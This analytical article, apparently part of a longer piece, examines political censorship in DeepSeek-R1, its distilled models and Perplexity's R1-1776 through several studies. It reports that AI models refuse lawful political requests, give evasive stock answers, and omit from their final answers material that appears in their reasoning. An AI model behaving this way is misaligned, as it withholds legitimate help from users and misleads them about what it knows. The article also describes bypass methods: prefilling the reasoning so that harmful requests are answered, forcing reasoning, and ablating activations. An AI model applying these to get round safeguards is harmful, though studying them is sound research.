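DeepSeek trained the distilled models mostly on data from an earlier version of R1, not on the finished model's answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used the same set of about 800,000 examples for R1's second round of fine-tuning and for the distilled models. It assembled the set before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which included safety training. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek documents no safety training for these models.

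So if a distilled model censors, it learned to either from those 800,000 examples or from the model that DeepSeek started with. The starting model could explain the censorship in the Qwen versions, because Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is also a Chinese company. It is a poor explanation for the 70B model, since Llama-3.3-70B answered in the categories where its distilled version refused. When the Qwen versions refused, they also produced an empty reasoning section in R1's format, which they must have learned from DeepSeek's data.

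Distilled models built on different base models show similar refusal habits. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave models harmful requests, including one for help with identity theft, and supplied the first sentence of the model's reasoning. When that sentence began "someone is asking me how to", the 8B Llama model refused all 15 times. When the sentence instead described the model as "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the model nearly always complied. The 7B Qwen model responded in much the same way. The researchers suggest that both models inherited the pattern from R1. This makes it more plausible that the shared data also passed on political refusals, although the test did not involve China.

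The censorship therefore most likely came from the second round of fine-tuning, specifically its roughly 178,000 general examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from the data for V3. But V3 answered most of the questions that R1 censored, so the reused examples alone don't explain R1's behaviour. Either DeepSeek added more political examples for R1, or the final reinforcement learning strengthened an existing tendency.

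There is some evidence that the final round of training made R1 refuse more. That round included 12,000 questions on harmlessness, and R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 66.9% to 63.7% over the round, while its score on the English version rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. When DeepSeek released R1, it blamed the low Chinese score mainly on refusals that followed safety training, and said R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

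This is only indirect evidence about political censorship. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused, and R1 usually gives a stock answer to political questions rather than refusing them. The score had also changed more between earlier stages of training, and the version just before the final round still scored below 70%.

The evidence fits better with censorship that began in the shared fine-tuning data, and that reinforcement learning may have strengthened, than with censorship that came mainly from the final round of reinforcement learning. If the low rates R1dacted reports for the distilled models reflected what those models had learned, the shared data would have contained little censorship, and the final round would probably be the main source. But that is hard to reconcile with the results for the 70B model, and the template is a reasonable explanation for the low rates. Testing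 Dev3, DeepSeek's name for the version of R1 from just before the final round, would show how much each stage contributed.

None of this shows how much of the censorship DeepSeek intended. Rager and colleagues note that refusals can come from deliberate training or from a model generalising too far, and that outsiders cannot tell which without the training data. In the Taiwan experiment, training examples about one subject led to censorship of others. R1 censors questions in all 96 categories that R1dacted tested, but DeepSeek may not have written training examples for each one.

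## What remains when R1 is made to answer

R1 almost always skips its reasoning when it censors a question, so Naseh and colleagues tested whether it would still censor if it reasoned first. When they induced it to reason, R1 fully answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts.

DeepSeek's training therefore did not erase R1's information about these subjects. The researchers did not change R1's weights or give it any facts, so the information must already have been in the weights. R1's censorship is also too consistent for chance to explain much of the change in its responses.

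The figure does not measure accuracy, because R1dacted does not count errors or omissions as censorship. A response about Tiananmen could give the wrong date, leave out the deaths or favour the government's account and still count as a full answer.

### The remaining 215 prompts

R1 still censored its answers to 215 prompts. In 13 cases it skipped the reasoning anyway and refused (Type 2). In the other 202 it wrote its reasoning and then refused or gave a stock answer (Type 3). Stock answers without reasoning, which had made up nearly all of the original responses, disappeared.

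Type 3 responses are only 2% of the total, but they show that R1 can censor an answer even when it doesn't skip its reasoning. If they resemble QwQ-32B's refusal to discuss Tiananmen, a user who reads the reasoning could learn what the final answer leaves out.

### Perplexity's retrained version

The AI search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship permanently by training R1 further, which produced R1-1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to detect those topics and used it to select 40,000 prompts. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on these examples.

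Perplexity's download page for R1-1776 describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or "overly sanitized" replies. They flagged none of R1-1776's replies, about 85% of R1's and 73% of DeepSeek-V3's. R1-1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of R1 on three general benchmarks, and it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against R1's 80.96%.

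Perplexity's figure for V3 is far above the 13.4% in R1dacted. Perplexity used different prompts and a broader definition of censorship, so V3 may often give one-sided answers that R1dacted would not count as censored. If so, V3 is less open than R1dacted's figure suggests.

Naseh and colleagues also tested R1-1776 on all 10,030 of their prompts, which Perplexity had not chosen, and found no censored responses of any type. They then drew 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, to compare its answers with those R1 gave after reasoning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, each judged which answer in every pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 also judged which was closer to an answer from o3-mini-high.

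| Result | R1, induced to reason | R1-1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 responses, out of 10,030 | 13 | 0 |
| Type 3 responses, out of 10,030 | 202 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 judged it more accurate | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| o3 judged it more accurate | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 judged it closer to o3-mini-high | 69.83% | 30.17% |

One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1-1776's answer described Qin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false and chose R1's answer, which traced Qin's activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described Qin as a founder of the China Democracy Party who had signed Charter 08 but not written it.

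Both of R1-1776's errors exaggerate Qin's role in famous events. A model might make such mistakes if it had been trained to discuss dissidents freely but not trained on enough information about them. But this is one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their point.

### How far to trust the comparison

The preferences are too large to be sampling noise, which for 600 prompts is about four percentage points either way. But they are little evidence of how accurate either model is, because the judges had to choose one answer even if both were right or both were wrong. If GPT-4.1 chose at random whenever it saw no difference, R1 could have reached 58% by being better on only 16% of the questions and no worse on the rest. The same score was also possible if the two models differed on every question and R1 won slightly more often.

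No human checked the facts, including those in GPT-4.1's verdict on Qin. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank found that AI judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. Frank used different judges and a different task, but his result is a reason not to treat GPT-4.1 and o3 as substitutes for someone who knows Chinese history. Their agreement is also weak confirmation, since OpenAI trained both.

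The comparison with o3-mini-high is harder to interpret because Naseh and colleagues treat that model as relatively unbiased on China without testing this, and Amed and Knockel's results give reason to doubt it. An answer could also be closer to o3-mini-high's because it has a similar length or layout, or makes the same mistakes. R1-1776 may have drifted towards criticism of the Chinese government, as its training might encourage, but a preference for R1's answers doesn't establish that.

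The comparison supports the more modest claim that R1's answers after reasoning were at least competitive with those of a model Perplexity had trained specifically to answer these questions. That would be surprising if DeepSeek's censorship training had badly damaged R1's knowledge.

### Censorship that returned after compression

Refusals reappeared in a compressed version of R1-1776, so the model's perfect score does not mean that Perplexity had deleted the censorship. Rager and colleagues tested two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1-1776, which Perplexity made from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. One stored each weight in 16 bits, and the other rounded the weights to fit into 8 bits, a common way to reduce the cost of running a model. The 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government, and the 16-bit version refused none of them.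 Asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit version left its reasoning empty and gave the same stock refusal as R1.

Rounding a model's weights does not add political opinions, so the refusals must have survived Perplexity's training in some form. A likely explanation is that the training changed many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled some of those changes. Rager and colleagues did not test this directly or compare 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the full-size R1-1776.

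The problem also reached paying customers, because Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit version but was running the 8-bit one in its commercial API, as one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also collected R1-1776's answers through Perplexity's API, but don't say when. They probably did so after the fix, because the faulty version is unlikely to have answered all 10,030 questions.

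### Skipping the reasoning on harmless questions

If R1 censors less when it reasons, similar models might refuse more when they can't reason. Rager and colleagues took 100 harmless questions that the distilled 70B model normally answered and made it respond with empty reasoning. It refused three, including one about types of tea and where they come from.

Empty reasoning therefore doesn't explain the censorship by itself, and the subject of the question must matter too. The best explanation for both experiments is that the models learned to close the reasoning section when a question is politically sensitive, and then recite or refuse. Keeping them from closing it usually prevents the recitation or refusal, but forcing them to close it on a question about tea seldom produces either. This explanation assumes that R1 and the distilled model work alike, since the researchers ran only one of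 the two experiments on each.

Rager and colleagues also looked for a weaker effect. Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. They subtracted the logit of "Okay" from that of "Sorry" at the start of the answer, and divided the difference after empty reasoning by the difference after normal reasoning:

*S* = (Sorry − Okay, after empty reasoning) / (Sorry − Okay, after normal reasoning).

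The ratio *S* was 3.43, and the researchers concluded that empty reasoning makes refusal more likely. That follows only if both differences are positive, meaning that the model already preferred "Sorry" to "Okay". If the differences were −2 after normal reasoning and −6.86 after empty reasoning, *S* would also be 3.43, but "Sorry" would have become less likely. The three refusals are better evidence because the ratio alone doesn't show which happened.

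### A shallow habit or trained content

These experiments are consistent with two interpretations of R1's censorship. The first is that it is a shallow behavior that takes effect at the start of a response and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The second is that DeepSeek also trained political content into R1, which shapes its answers even when it reasons.

The 97.86% result is the main evidence that R1's censorship is a habit. Frank offers some support from four other models, including a 7B model distilled from R1. Frank found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished sensitive Chinese topics from comparable neutral ones, and removed it while the models were answering. Three of them then gave accurate answers, so their knowledge was largely separate from whatever had suppressed it. The fourth replaced the censored facts with invented ones in 72% of cases, which suggests that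 knowledge and suppression are not always so easy to separate.

A test of R1 on two services also fits this reading. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers to 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. The copy of R1 on one service stood out in all ten categories, but the copy on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about American politics. If Amazon was running the same weights, the difference must come from how each service ran them. A chat template that made R1 reason first could have this effect, but so could a filter on the other service, and the study does not identify the cause.

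The argument that R1 learned political content in training rests on what it writes when it does reason. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 on ten questions about the status of Taiwan, and R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English. Its reasoning repeated the official claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" and included a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. Reasoning before answering did not help on this test because the reasoning already contained the government's position.

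Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a different problem, which is that R1 sometimes left material from its reasoning out of its answer. When they asked R1 to comment on their 646 sensitive topics, it reasoned about nearly all of them, unlike in R1dacted. This may be because the requests were milder or because DeepSeek's API started the responses differently. For 72 topics (11.1%), words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

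This is suggestive, but matching words is a crude test, since an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its name. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, lost all its keywords, but with so few topics that would happen about one time in ten even if their true rate were also 11%. The difference between sensitive and comparison topics was statistically significant on a finer measure, the share of keywords that carried over into the answer.

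Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. Compared with V3's replies, R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact", and contained more words that are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation". But V3 received the reasoning without the original question, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering a question. Other words that R1 "omitted", including "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", are ones we would expect in a review. V3 is also an odd standard for uncensored writing. The missing keywords are better evidence, although a filter on DeepSeek's API could have caused some of the losses.

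The two readings are compatible, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, takes a position between them. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge, so there is no neutral model underneath to uncover. Lin describes R1's censorship as a substantial part of what the model learned, which developers can partly edit and which DeepSeek supplements with filters on its own service.

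Lin ran no new experiments, but the position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Users can easily get R1 past its censorship for a single answer, which is hard to explain if the censorship affects all of the model's knowledge. But the 8-bit results suggest that the censorship is harder to remove permanently, and the Type 3 responses and the Taiwan reasoning show that it can extend beyond the first few words. It is still unclear how much the censorship slants the 97.86% of responses that counted as full answers, because nobody has checked a large sample of them against reliable sources.

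### Evidence from newer models

Later studies of Chinese models put more weight on slanted answers and less on refusals. Frank compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and found that refusals on sensitive topics fell from 25% to zero while the answers became more slanted towards the Chinese government. A newer DeepSeek model could likewise stop refusing without becoming more informative.

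NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In a later NIST comparison, R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when prompted in Chinese. This figure can't be compared with R1dacted's censorship rate in Chinese, because a stock answer may avoid a question without endorsing the claim NIST was checking.

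In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether models treat China differently from other countries. They asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece, changing only whether each request was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: fictional place |
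|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even in support of a government, across all three settings. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet in a separate test in Chinese, three of the four correctly recognised 95.2% of such criticism as involving no mobilisation so, as with R1, a model may not help with a request even when it can work out the answer. When the researchers made the original requests in Chinese, 23% of the replies avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English, so counting only refusals would miss much of the restriction.

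Liu and colleagues point out that the gap between China and elsewhere also appears in the two open-weight models, which would suggest that it can come from the weights themselves. But only one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, is Chinese; the other is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their combined gap of about 15 points is also smaller than the American models' gap of 23. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate restrictions in the weights from those that a service adds. They also ran every model without its reasoning mode, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have reduced the refusals.

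Newer DeepSeek models would allow a cleaner test. One is V4 Pro, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed about eight months behind the frontier in capability in April 2026. Because its weights are open, researchers could run it on their own machines, ask it R1dacted's questions with and without reasoning, and have people who know the subjects check the answers.
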